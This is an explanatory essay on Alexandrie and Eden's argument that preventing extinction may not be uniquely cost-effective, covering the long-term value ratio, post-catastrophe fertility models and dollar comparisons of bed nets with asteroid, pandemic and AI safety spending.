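# What Gustav Alexandrie's work implies for prioritizing AI existential risk reduction

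## The case for putting extinction risk first, and a ratio for testing it

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Many philosophers and philanthropists hold that reducing it should come before every other good cause, at least for a longtermist, meaning here a donor who gives equal weight to present and future lives. They hold this because extinction would remove all future generations, while a smaller disaster would leave survivors who could rebuild. The same reasoning supports a good deal of spending on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), since some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethics behind this view but dispute its demographic assumptions. They argue that other uses of a donor's money may do at least as much for the long run as preventing extinction.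 They mention AI only in passing, so finding out what follows for AI requires applying their method to a case they did not work through.

Gustav Alexandrie is a doctoral student in economics at the University of Zurich whose main interest is welfare economics. Maya Eden became a professor of economics there in July 2024, after a doctorate at MIT and six years at the World Bank (Le Goff 2024, *Maya Eden joins us as affiliated professor*).

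The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, issued the paper as a working paper in July 2023, when Alexandrie worked at the institute and Eden at Brandeis University. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) then included it as chapter 20 of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in August 2025. "Existential Risk" in the title became "Extinction Risk", which fits the argument better. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. If a war killed most of humanity and the population never recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Alexandrie and Eden's case depends on taking such disasters seriously. They argue against giving extinction special status, so a donor who already worries about every kind of existential risk has less to disagree with than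 the 2023 title suggested.

### Parfit's comparison

The reasoning they challenge goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which gap is larger, the one between no catastrophe and 99% dead or the one between 99% and 100%.

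In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 99% means 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction means another 80 million. If only the present generation counts, the first loss is therefore 99 times as large as the second. Parfit thought the second loss was greater once all generations count. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years. On this view, the last 80 million people matter so much because they could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live.

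Parfit's answer requires that a life in the year 10,000 count for as much as a life today. Economists call this a zero rate of pure time preference. A planner can still discount future money, because an extra dollar does less for richer descendants. Alexandrie and Eden find the same reasoning in published cost-effectiveness studies of asteroids, climate change and pandemics, and call it the long-run argument.

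Parfit's answer assumes that the survivors would repopulate the world. Suppose instead that the 80 million survivors had so few descendants that humanity always stayed at 1% of the size it would otherwise have reached. The 99% catastrophe would then destroy 99% of the future as well as 99% of the present, and extinction would take only the remaining 1%. The gap between no catastrophe and the 99% catastrophe would again be larger than the gap between that catastrophe and extinction, as it was when only the present generation counted.

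### The argument in premises

To find out exactly where that assumption enters, Alexandrie and Eden restate the long-run argument for what they call population-affecting interventions. These are actions whose value comes mainly from how many people live, and only to a minor degree from how well they live. Handing out malaria nets is one, and so is preventing extinction. The category also includes actions that save nobody directly, such as changing norms about family size or enlarging the supply of natural resources. The argument has two premises:

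- **P1.** The value of such an action is roughly proportional to the increase it brings about in the expected long-run population.
- **P2.** An extra charitable dollar raises the expected long-run population more when it goes to extinction prevention than when it goes to any other population-affecting intervention.

It follows that the extra dollar does the most good in extinction prevention.

P1 rests on two claims. *Generalized totalism* holds that each additional good life adds the same amount of social value, no matter when someone lives it. *Astronomical stakes* holds that, in expectation, the far future contains the vast majority of all lives, and that those lives are good. Philosophers have contested both. David Thorstad, one of the editors of the 2025 book, has argued against expecting so vast a future. On the other side, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas showed that even some theories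 that reject simple addition, such as average utilitarianism, recommend the same things in practice if there is a large enough population that nobody's choices affect. Alexandrie and Eden note the dispute but grant P1, so a longtermist can't answer their challenge by repeating how much the future matters.

They attack P2, which also rests on two claims. *Recovery* is the assumption that the population returns to its earlier path after any catastrophe short of extinction. *Priority of saving lives* is the assumption that the cheapest way to raise the long-run population is to save lives rather than, say, add natural resources. If Recovery is true, providing a malaria net or averting a war changes the population only temporarily, and preventing extinction is the only way of saving lives that has a lasting effect on it. If Priority of saving lives is also true, no other kind of action does better,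 and P2 follows. Alexandrie and Eden argue that only one of three standard models of fertility clearly yields Recovery, and that Priority of saving lives can fail in that model.

P2 could still be true without the arguments that support it. Extinction prevention could be the best use of money if, for instance, a small sum greatly reduced the risk. A proper test requires estimates of how much a dollar reduces each risk, and nobody has good ones. The most original part of the paper is a way of comparing risks without those estimates.

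### Deriving the long-term value ratio

The derivation starts with governments. Alexandrie and Eden imagine policymakers who count only the people alive now and who divide a fixed budget among n possible bad events. For each event i, the symbols mean the following:

- pᵢ is the probability that the event happens.
- mᵢ is the money that policymakers spend to avert it.
- Cᵢ is the function that links the two, so that pᵢ = Cᵢ(mᵢ). More money lowers the probability, but by less and less, because the best opportunities go first.
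- Uᵢ is the number of present lives if the event happens, as a share of the number without any catastrophe. That baseline is U₀ = 1.
- Wᵢ is the corresponding share for all present and future lives, with the baseline W₀ = 1.

An event that kills a quarter of the people alive today has Uᵢ = 0.75. If it also removes a quarter of everyone who would ever have lived, Wᵢ is 0.75 too.

The policymakers want the highest expected value of U, which is (1 − Σpᵢ)U₀ + ΣpᵢUᵢ. As long as a dollar does more good against one risk than against another, they gain by moving money to where it does more. Each move lowers the return in the place that receives the money, and they stop when the returns are equal:

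C′ᵢ(mᵢ\*) × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ, for every event i.

Here mᵢ\* is the best level of spending from the policymakers' point of view, and C′ᵢ(mᵢ\*) is the change in probability from one more dollar at that level. Both factors on the left are negative, so λ is positive. λ is the benefit of the last dollar, measured in present lives, and is the same for every risk.

For example, suppose the last million dollars that policymakers spend on preventing extinction lowers its probability by one in a billion. The last million they spend on preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10% of humanity must then lower that catastrophe's probability by ten in a billion, because preventing it would save only a tenth as many people. If that million achieved less, they would shift money to preventing extinction.

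Now a longtermist donor comes along, with too little money to change any of these rates. She cares about W, so her benefit from a dollar against risk i is C′ᵢ(mᵢ\*) × (Wᵢ − W₀). The policymakers' condition can be rearranged to C′ᵢ(mᵢ\*) = λ/(Uᵢ − U₀). Substituting this into her benefit gives

λ × (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀).

Since λ is the same for every risk, she can rank the risks by the fraction alone. This fraction is called the long-term value ratio. It is the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in an event, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. The ratio doesn't include how hard each risk is to reduce, because the policymakers already accounted for that when they divided their budget.

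Near-term extinction leaves no lives on either count, so Uᵢ and Wᵢ are both 0 and the ratio is (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1. This value follows from the choice of scale and is not a finding about the world. The ratio is useful for checking whether anything else scores above or below 1.

| Event | Present lives lost | All lives lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% catastrophe, population largely recovers | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
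| 10% catastrophe, the gap never closes | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 10% catastrophe, the loss grows over time | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |

The earlier invented numbers give the same ranking. A million dollars spent on preventing extinction saves, in expectation, one billionth of all lives that will ever exist. Spent on preventing the 10% catastrophe, it buys ten times the reduction in probability. If that catastrophe would lead to the loss of 2% of all lives, the spending saves 0.2 billionths, a fifth of what extinction work saves. If the loss would be 15%, it saves 1.5 billionths, which is more than extinction work saves.

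In a 2025 forum summary of the chapter, Alexandrie reversed this relationship. Using the same 10% catastrophe, he wrote that recovery puts the ratio above 1 and that amplification, his word for a loss that grows, puts it below 1. His definition implies the opposite, and the relationship is correct in the paper. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that extinction work beats work on smaller catastrophes only if the population would at least partly recover from them.

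The ratio falls further below 1 the faster the population recovers and the longer humanity lasts afterwards. Suppose humanity has 10,000 generations of equal size ahead of it, and that a 10% loss fades steadily over the first ten. The average shortfall in those ten generations is about 5%, which comes to 0.005% of all lives. The ratio is then 0.0005, and a dollar spent against extinction does 2,000 times as much good as a dollar spent against the smaller catastrophe. As the share of generations living after the recovery approaches 100%, the ratio approaches zero. So for anyone who expects a long future, whether Recovery holds changes the ratio by orders of magnitude.

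The ratio also sets a different test from Parfit's comparison. Suppose that after the catastrophe that kills 99%, the survivors' descendants eventually make up 30% of the lives that would otherwise have followed. The catastrophe then eliminates 70% of those lives and extinction would eliminate the other 30%, so Parfit's ordering of the gaps fails. But the catastrophe's ratio is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so preventing extinction still does more good per dollar. In Alexandrie and Eden's framework, a modest recovery is enough to keep extinction prevention ahead, though its lead is then small.

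### What the ratio takes for granted

This argument assumes that policymakers allocate spending optimally by their own standard. If they spend nothing on a risk, the equality breaks down. The first dollar spent on it may be worth less to them than λ, in which case the ratio overstates what a donor could achieve. If they spend far too little by their own standard, which is a real possibility for a new risk such as AI, the ratio understates what a donor could achieve.

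Governments may also react to the donor. When a philanthropist pays for asteroid detection, a space agency might cut its own detection budget, freeing public money for other purposes. Alexandrie and Eden set this complication aside, but they suggest it may matter less if the longtermist spends her money trying to persuade policymakers to reallocate public funds.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness for an effective altruist audience, raised a more basic problem in August 2026. The derivation gives every event its own budget and its own function Cᵢ, but real spending does not divide up that way. Each dollar of pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of a mild epidemic, of a catastrophic pandemic and of one that kills everybody. Policymakers therefore have no separate budget for the catastrophic pandemic, and the condition that equalizes returns event by event cannot be applied.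 A donor also shifts the whole range of outcomes from a given hazard, not just the risk of a disaster of one particular size, and no single ratio describes that shift.

The algebra works again if we assume that policymakers fund programmes instead of events. They would then equalize the present lives saved by the last dollar spent on each programme. The same substitution as before gives each programme a ratio, which is a weighted average of the ratios for the events it makes less likely. Each event's weight is the share of the present lives the programme is expected to save that comes from averting that event. This average is close to the severity-weighted one that Grilo proposes donors should care about.

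Grilo argues that bundling doesn't put extinction back in its special place, because money labelled "extinction prevention" also averts many smaller disasters. Most disasters are mild, and in the one fertility model for which Alexandrie and Eden calculated figures, losses below about 13% of the population have ratios under 1. A programme against ordinary catastrophes would therefore seem to average below extinction's ratio of 1. But the ratio for extinction prevention spending is also an average, and the same mild disasters move it away from 1.

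Suppose one pandemic programme aims at extinction, and 40% of the present lives it is expected to save come from averting extinction, with the rest from averting 10% catastrophes. For another programme, aimed at ordinary outbreaks, the extinction share is only 5%. If the 10% catastrophe has a ratio of 0.2, the programmes score 0.52 and 0.24, so a fivefold difference between the events becomes a roughly twofold difference between the programmes. If the 10% catastrophe has a ratio of 1.5, the scores are 1.3 and about 1.48, and the ordinary programme scores slightly higher. In both cases, the programmes rank in the same order as the separate events would, but the gap is narrower.

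Grilo concludes that bundling makes it harder to show that some other cause beats extinction prevention, and equally hard to show that extinction prevention is better than every other cause. To reverse the ranking, someone would have to show that programmes against extinction and programmes against moderate disasters differ systematically in the mix of severities they reduce. He says he knows of no such argument. He also grants that his objection doesn't refute the paper's stated conclusion, since Alexandrie and Eden claim only that interventions as good as extinction prevention may exist.

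The narrowing has limits. If populations recover fully and humanity lasts a very long time, the ratio for a 10% catastrophe is close to zero, and a programme's score is the share of the present lives it saves that comes from averting extinction. The two pandemic programmes would then score about 0.4 and 0.05, and donors should take that eightfold difference into account.

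## Does the population recover after a catastrophe?

The ratio for a catastrophe short of extinction depends on how many children the survivors and their descendants have. Alexandrie and Eden begin with a pure population shock, an event that kills people but leaves capital and natural resources intact, as a pandemic might. If half the population dies, each surviving farmer has twice as much land and each factory worker has twice as many machines. An extra hour of work then produces more, so wages rise. Average wealth also rises because fewer people own the same property. Something similar seems to have happened after the Black Death, though historians disagree about how much workers gained and how much of the gain was due to the deaths.

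It is less clear whether richer survivors would have more children. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of fertility.

In the *social determinants model*, customs determine how many children families want, regardless of wages or wealth. If half of humanity dies, the population may still grow, but every later generation is half the size it would have been, at least until customs change. The ratio is therefore 1 for a catastrophe of any size, so preventing extinction has no advantage over preventing smaller disasters.

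The *Malthusian model* assumes that a fixed supply of natural resources limits the population. A shock leaves more resources for each survivor, so incomes rise, people can afford more children, and births exceed deaths until the population returns to its old size. Thomas Malthus thought that a population at this limit would live at bare subsistence, but Alexandrie and Eden use the name for any model in which resources limit the population, including some where people at the limit live well. The population recovers in all of these models, so the ratio is below 1.

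The *Barro-Becker model*, which the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker published in 1988 and 1989, is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. It has no fixed natural resources, only capital that people can reproduce. Higher income again lets parents afford more children, which economists call the income effect. But higher wages also discourage births, because parents give up more income when they take time away from work to raise children. If this substitution effect is stronger than the income effect, the original population loss grows.

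### The Barro-Becker calibration

To see which effect is stronger, Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into the model. The utility of a person in generation t is

uₜ = cₜ^σ + α nₜ^(1−ε) uₜ₊₁.

Here cₜ is the person's consumption, nₜ is the number of children, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility each child can expect. The parameter α measures how much people value having children, while σ and ε control how quickly the value of extra consumption and extra children declines. Without technological growth, each child costs a + bwₜ, where a is the cost in goods, b is the fraction of a parent's working time each child takes, and wₜ is the wage. Parents also leave capital to each child.

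Parents do not take the size of the population into account in their decisions. After a shock, capital per person is unusually high, and birth rates differ from replacement until it returns to normal. Births then settle at replacement again, and the population stays at whatever size it has reached, with no tendency to return to its earlier size.

Each generation in the calibration lasts 25 years, a child takes up 16% of a parent's working time, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Alexandrie and Eden took the preference and child-cost parameters from earlier work by Juan Carlos Córdoba, except α, which they chose to keep the population constant without a shock. They set technological growth to zero, hypothesizing that new ideas will become ever harder to find and that maintaining existing knowledge will absorb more resources.

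With these values, extra births partly make up for a shock that kills less than about 13% of the population, while the losses from a larger shock grow. The ratio is highest for a shock of about 35%, at just under 2.4 according to Grilo's summary, so a dollar spent on preventing that catastrophe would do more than twice as much good as one spent on preventing extinction.

At the curve's peak, a 35% loss has a ratio of 2.4, which means a permanent loss of about 84%. In a world of 8 billion people, 2.8 billion would die, and the 5.2 billion survivors would have so few descendants that the population would settle at around 1.3 billion. This would happen even though the survivors were richer than before and their farms and factories were undamaged. Alexandrie and Eden warn that the calibration shows only that ratios above 1 are possible, and that caution seems right given what the curve implies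 at its peak.

The ratio also has an upper limit in any model. No catastrophe can eliminate more than 100% of future lives, so the ratio can't exceed 2 for one that kills 50% of humanity, or about 1.1 for one that kills 90%.

### Catastrophes that also destroy capital

Another result, about all-factor shocks, does not depend on parameter values. Alexandrie defines an all-factor shock in his forum summary as an event that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. The paper's example is a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and destroys half of the capital stock.

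The argument assumes constant returns to scale, which means that halving every input halves output. If output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, then output per worker is (K/L)^(1/3). The war halves both K and L, so K/L stays the same, as do wages, the return on capital and wealth per person. Parents face the same choices as before, so they each have as many children as before. The population stays 50% below its earlier path, and the ratio is exactly 1.

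In a Malthusian world, however, production also depends on land and minerals. If a war kills half the population and levels cities but spares farmland, each survivor has twice as much land, and the population recovers. The population would stay smaller only if the war also permanently destroyed half of the natural resources.

| Model | People die, all else intact | People and capital lost equally, natural resources intact | All three lost equally |
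|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Below 1 for losses under about 13%, above 1 for larger ones | 1 | 1 (the model has no natural resources) |
| Malthusian | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 |

Hardly any catastrophe would fit the last column. Climate change could permanently ruin some land, but a war or an asteroid would probably do more lasting damage to people and buildings than to ore deposits and soil. So the all-factor result is more robust than the calibration, but it doesn't settle the question for anyone who expects natural resources to limit the population again. It also leaves out the possibility that a smaller population would invent less, a simplification Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge.

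### Would selection bring back Malthusian limits?

Economists broadly regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern fertility. With industrialization, people used natural resources so much more efficiently that resources stopped limiting the population, and fertility fell as people grew richer. But Alexandrie and Eden describe two ways the limits could return. One is rapid growth driven by AI. The other is evolution. If the children of large families tend to have large families themselves, their share of the population should rise until resources run short.

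A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said they had only skimmed the paper, thought it mentioned this second possibility without answering it. They argued that over hundreds of generations, selection would very strongly favor genes and culture that raise fertility, and that a population could stay far below the size its resources allowed only if something stopped people from having children. They saw little reason to take the other two models seriously over 100,000 years or more.

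Alexandrie replied, noting that Eden might not agree. He said everyone should be very uncertain about population dynamics after a catastrophe, and gave two reasons to doubt that the Malthusian model would eventually hold. First, research shows that inherited fertility need not produce growth. Second, humanity might not last long enough for the commenter's timescale to matter. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

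Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a group can have higher fertility than its neighbours and still fail to replace itself. Using surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, they compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed fertility fell by roughly 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

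Arenberg and colleagues' other point is that some children leave the high-fertility group. Suppose the average woman in the group has F daughters, and a fraction p of them also want large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1, even if F is well above 1. They also give an example with movement in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom keep their mothers' habits. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility type. The population declines in this example even though fertility clearly runs in families.

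The population declines slowly, though, by about 1.3% per generation, and it would grow if 82% of the high-fertility daughters kept their mothers' habits instead of 80%. Groups presumably differ in how many children they have and in how well they retain them, and selection favours groups that have more children and retain more of them. One such group would be enough to change the long-run outcome. Arenberg and colleagues accept that one could arise, and claim only that inherited fertility doesn't guarantee growth.

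Other models give the result the commenter expected. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, calibrated a model of cultural transmission to US and global data. In the model, high-fertility groups that retain most of their children became a larger share of the population and eventually made the whole population grow. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Kolk and colleagues found that low fertility can last only if people keep inventing new lifestyles that favour small families. The tendency to inherit fertility does look weak at present. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* shows that each additional sibling is associated with only about 4% higher fertility in those countries. This is a good reason to doubt that selection will raise fertility soon, but it is much weaker evidence about the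 next 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations.

Alexandrie's point about survival also holds only if selection is very slow. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears wrote a chapter on falling fertility for the same Oxford volume. Their 2023 draft, *With a Whimper*, cites an estimate from Warren's simulations that a small group with consistently very high fertility would need around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. At a 1% risk per century, humanity has a 93% chance of lasting that long.

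The ratio can be calculated for different recovery speeds by assuming that the population would otherwise have been constant, that the extinction risk is always 1% per century, and that the whole loss lasts until a certain date and then disappears. Under these assumptions, the ratio is the share of expected future life that comes before the recovery.

| Time until recovery | Chance humanity survives until then | Ratio |
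|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 93% | 0.07 |
| 3,000 years | 74% | 0.26 |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 0.63 |
| 100,000 years | 0.004% | almost 1 |

If the population recovers from a smaller catastrophe within 3,000 years, preventing extinction would be about four times as valuable per dollar as preventing the smaller catastrophe, even with Alexandrie's figure for extinction risk.

The risk may not stay at 1% either. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it stays there, in which case humanity can expect to last about another 10,000 years, and a 1% chance that it soon falls nearly to zero and humanity survives for 10 million years. The long future then contributes 100,000 years to the expected total and the short one 9,900, so about 91% of expected future life is in the long future, where selection has ample time to work. Alexandrie and Eden concede in a footnote that Malthusian futures could dominate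 the calculation in this way even if they are improbable, and they say their challenge is most pressing if fertility stays low or if humanity faces a high risk of extinction from other causes.

The commenter allowed for an exception, since a civilization that had brought its risks close to zero might also control its population. Even then, the loss might not be permanent. If people chose a population size to suit the available resources, they would probably choose the same number whether or not a war had killed 10% of their ancestors long before. The loss lasts only if the later population size still depends on the earlier one, as it does when custom fixes the number of children per family and nothing limits the total.

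*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* discusses the related doubt that humanity may never try to maximize its numbers. But selection works without anyone trying, as long as some groups keep having more children than others and enough of those children stay in their group.

Alexandrie and Eden's argument still has some force if recovery is likely but not certain, because a donor should then average over the possibilities. If a fifth of all expected future lives are in worlds where the population never recovers, a 10% catastrophe eliminates at least 2% of future lives, and its ratio is at least 0.2. Extinction prevention is then at most five times as good, rather than thousands of times. But that fifth is a share of lives, and Malthusian worlds, where the population does recover, may hold far more people. Worlds without recovery could therefore be quite probable and still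 contain only a small share of expected future lives.

### Shrinking populations and depleted resources

Geruso and Spears consider how the population may shrink over the next few centuries even without a catastrophe. In their scenario, fertility everywhere converges to the 2020 US rate of 1.66 children per woman. Fewer than 30 billion more people would then ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million to less than 10 million by 2445.

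Geruso and Spears know of no force that would bring fertility back to two children per woman. In 27 countries with reliable records, the average number of children over a woman's lifetime has fallen below 1.9 for some generation born since 1950, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them. They do not treat continued decline as certain, and cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

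This supports Alexandrie and Eden's doubts about recovery, at least for the near future. A society that isn't replacing itself in prosperous times can't be relied on to make up the losses from a war. But low fertility also makes the war less important compared with the population decline it causes by itself. Replacement takes about 2.05 children per woman, so at 1.66 each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would bring the decline forward by roughly half a generation, and one that killed 50% by a little over three generations.

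Geruso and Spears worry mainly that a small population would be easier to wipe out and less able to sustain a complex economy. Selection might eventually raise fertility, but on Warren's estimate births could fall below 10 million a year well before then. A disaster at that point might kill everyone, even if a larger population would have survived it. A smaller catastrophe could therefore destroy more of the future than the fertility models imply, because those models include the missing descendants but not the extra risk to the remaining ones.

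The survivors of a collapse might also return to their old numbers and still lose most of their future. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. The next one has to develop with poorer ores and less fossil fuel, so it takes longer to get from inventing nuclear weapons to settling other stars, and it could destroy itself during that time. Arepo thinks nearly all the potential value of the future depends on settling other stars.

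If the chance of collapse is r per year and the dangerous period lasts N years, a civilization gets through it with probability (1 − r)^N. With r at 0.3% and N at 155, our own civilization, which is already 80 years in, has about an 80% chance of getting through the remaining 75. If depletion makes progress four times as slow, a second civilization faces 620 dangerous years and has a 16% chance. If progress is only 1.4 times as slow, its chance is 52%.

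To turn these figures into long-term value ratios, suppose a war kills half of humanity and causes a collapse, and that people always rebuild and try again, with the same slowdown after each further collapse. With a fourfold slowdown, the war removes about 81% of humanity's chance of reaching the stars, giving a ratio of 1.6. With a 1.4-fold slowdown, it removes only about 13%, giving a ratio of 0.27, because repeated attempts make up for most of the damage.

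So whether preventing such a war is better or worse than preventing extinction depends on the size of the slowdown, and Arepo doubts that anyone can sensibly estimate that even to within orders of magnitude. Survivors could reduce the slowdown by salvaging refined metal from the ruins, but Arepo expects the benefit to be small and temporary, because much of that metal would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years.

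## Comparing extinction-risk work with saving lives now

In the Barro-Becker model, a war that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves the population permanently smaller, so an action that adds both in equal proportion should leave it permanently larger. Alexandrie and Eden use this to answer two doubts about their all-factor result. Perhaps donors cannot prevent disasters that are so evenly destructive, or perhaps governments already take a longer view of them, and the long-term value ratio would then be misleading. So they describe something a donor could fund today and estimate its cost without using the ratio.

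### Bed nets plus capital

The package combines mosquito nets, which protect people in malarial regions, with a transfer of wealth to the same regions. The calculation goes as follows:

- Nets cost about $5,000 per life saved, according to a 2022 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- World output in 2021 was about $12,000 per person. Workers receive about two-thirds of it, which leaves $4,000 per person for the owners of capital.
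- Capital must earn enough to cover interest and depreciation, at about 5% a year each. If $4,000 is 10% of the capital per person, that capital is worth $40,000.
- Saving a life and adding one person's share of capital therefore costs $45,000, so $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life.
- In a world of 8 billion people, that raises the population by a fraction of 2.75 × 10^-13. If the increase is permanent, it adds the same fraction to all future generations. With 10^24 expected future lives, the gain is 2.75 × 10^11, or 275 billion lives.

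The capital makes up almost 90% of the cost. Without it, each extra worker would slightly reduce the capital available per worker, which would change wages, wealth and birth rates. In the many growth models that treat population as given, interest rates then rise and people invest more until the shortage is gone. In the Barro-Becker model, birth rates change during the adjustment, so the population can end up at a different size.

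The returns on the capital have to go to the people whose lives the nets saved. How many children they have will depend on their wealth as well as their wages, and they would be poorer than the calculation assumes if someone else owned the new capital. The donor also has to pay with money that would otherwise have gone to consumption. If she sells shares to build a road in a malarial region, she may only be moving investment from one place to another without adding to the world's capital stock.

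The $40,000 is a world average, and a family in a poor malarial region probably owns far less. Giving the family that much capital would make it much richer than its neighbours and might change how many children it has, which the package is supposed to avoid. The calculation doesn't capture this problem because it treats the world as a single economy of similar people.

Using either of two recent GiveWell-based figures for the cost of saving a life with nets changes the cost of the package by no more than about 2%. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the nets it funded in 2022–2024, and between $3,500 and $4,500 for its three other recommended programmes. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic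 Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, which works out at roughly $4,100 each.

### The estimates for asteroids, pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Alexandrie and Eden take the figure of 10^24 future lives and their two points of comparison from that paper.

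Greaves and MacAskill take the chance of an asteroid more than 10 km wide hitting the Earth in the next century to be 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that people could reduce that chance by a twentieth if they saw the asteroid coming. Finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most another $1.2 billion. Each $100 spent on the search would then save about 300,000 future lives in expectation.

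They combine two published estimates to get a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity this century. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1% of its size. That gives 200 million lives per $100, so the bed-net package appears to save more than 1,000 times as many lives for the same money.

Alexandrie and Eden end the comparison there, but Greaves and MacAskill also give an estimate for AI. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, and assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, or 1 in a trillion per $100. With 10^24 future lives, each $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation, about 3.6 times as many as the package saves.

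These estimates rest on evidence of very different quality. Astronomers know reasonably well how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but the chance of extinction after an impact and the benefit of a warning are assumptions. The published estimates for an extinction-level pandemic range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill regard their cost figure as very conservative, since $250 billion is at the top of the expected range and would also pay for general improvements to health care. Still, even a 1 in 50 risk would raise the pandemic figure to only 80 billion lives per $100, less than a third of the figure for the package.

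The AI estimate has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% risk is deliberately low compared with expert opinion, which they put at 1–10%. Using the 5% median from a survey of 352 AI researchers would multiply the result by 50. But they offer no data for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. If it prevented only 0.2%, with the risk still at 0.1%, the package would do better than AI safety work.

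The AI figure also covers more than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill include futures in which an AI system, or a dictator who uses one, controls a large and lasting civilization. Such a future could contain a huge number of people or conscious machines, and much of the loss would then come from how bad their lives were. Alexandrie and Eden's argument is about actions that matter mainly because they change the number of lives, so it doesn't cover this part of AI risk.

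Extinction work does better than the package if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 360,000. Providing the package for 8 billion people would cost $360 trillion, so each $1 billion spent on it increases the future population by one part in 360,000. The threshold doesn't depend on how many people will ever live, but it assumes that the package's effect on the population never fades.

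### How large a future?

Each long-run estimate multiplies a fraction of the future by the expected number of future lives. If that number falls, these estimates all fall in the same proportion and keep their ranking. If we count only the people they save directly, ordinary bed nets do the same amount of good however long humanity lasts.

If extinction risk is 1% per century, as Alexandrie suggests, humanity's expected future is about another 10,000 years. With a population of 8 billion and roughly 10 billion births per century, about 10^12 people would live in that time. The table compares this number with the original figure and with 10^14, Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

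| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^14 future lives | 10^12 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 100 | 1 |
| Bed nets plus capital | 275 billion | 28 | 0.3 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |
| Bed nets alone, direct effect only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 10^12 future lives, AI work still saves about 50 times as many lives as bed nets do directly, and the package saves about 14 times as many. But nets save about 100 times as many lives as pandemic prevention, and their advantage over asteroid detection is even larger. So a donor who accepts the 1% risk can't assume that everything aimed at the far future beats saving lives now.

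*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the possibility of extinction risk falling to nearly zero deserves real weight, and even a 1% chance of 10 million safe years would raise the expected number of lives about elevenfold. Pandemic prevention would then save about 0.002 lives per $100, still a tenth of the number bed nets save directly. A chance of settling other stars would raise these estimates far more.

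The figure of 10^24 comes from that possibility. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives in a set of scenarios by multiplying the duration of civilization by its carrying capacity, the largest population that its resources can support. The totals run from 10^14 for people who stay on Earth to 10^45 for digital minds throughout the Milky Way. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 expected lives, so they treat 10^24 as conservative.

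The calculation combines conflicting assumptions. It assumes that the gain in population from extra people today is permanent, which comes from a model without resource limits. It then multiplies that gain by a number of lives taken from futures where resources limit the population. In those futures the population is at carrying capacity, so the Malthusian model applies, and in that model extra people today have no lasting effect on population size.

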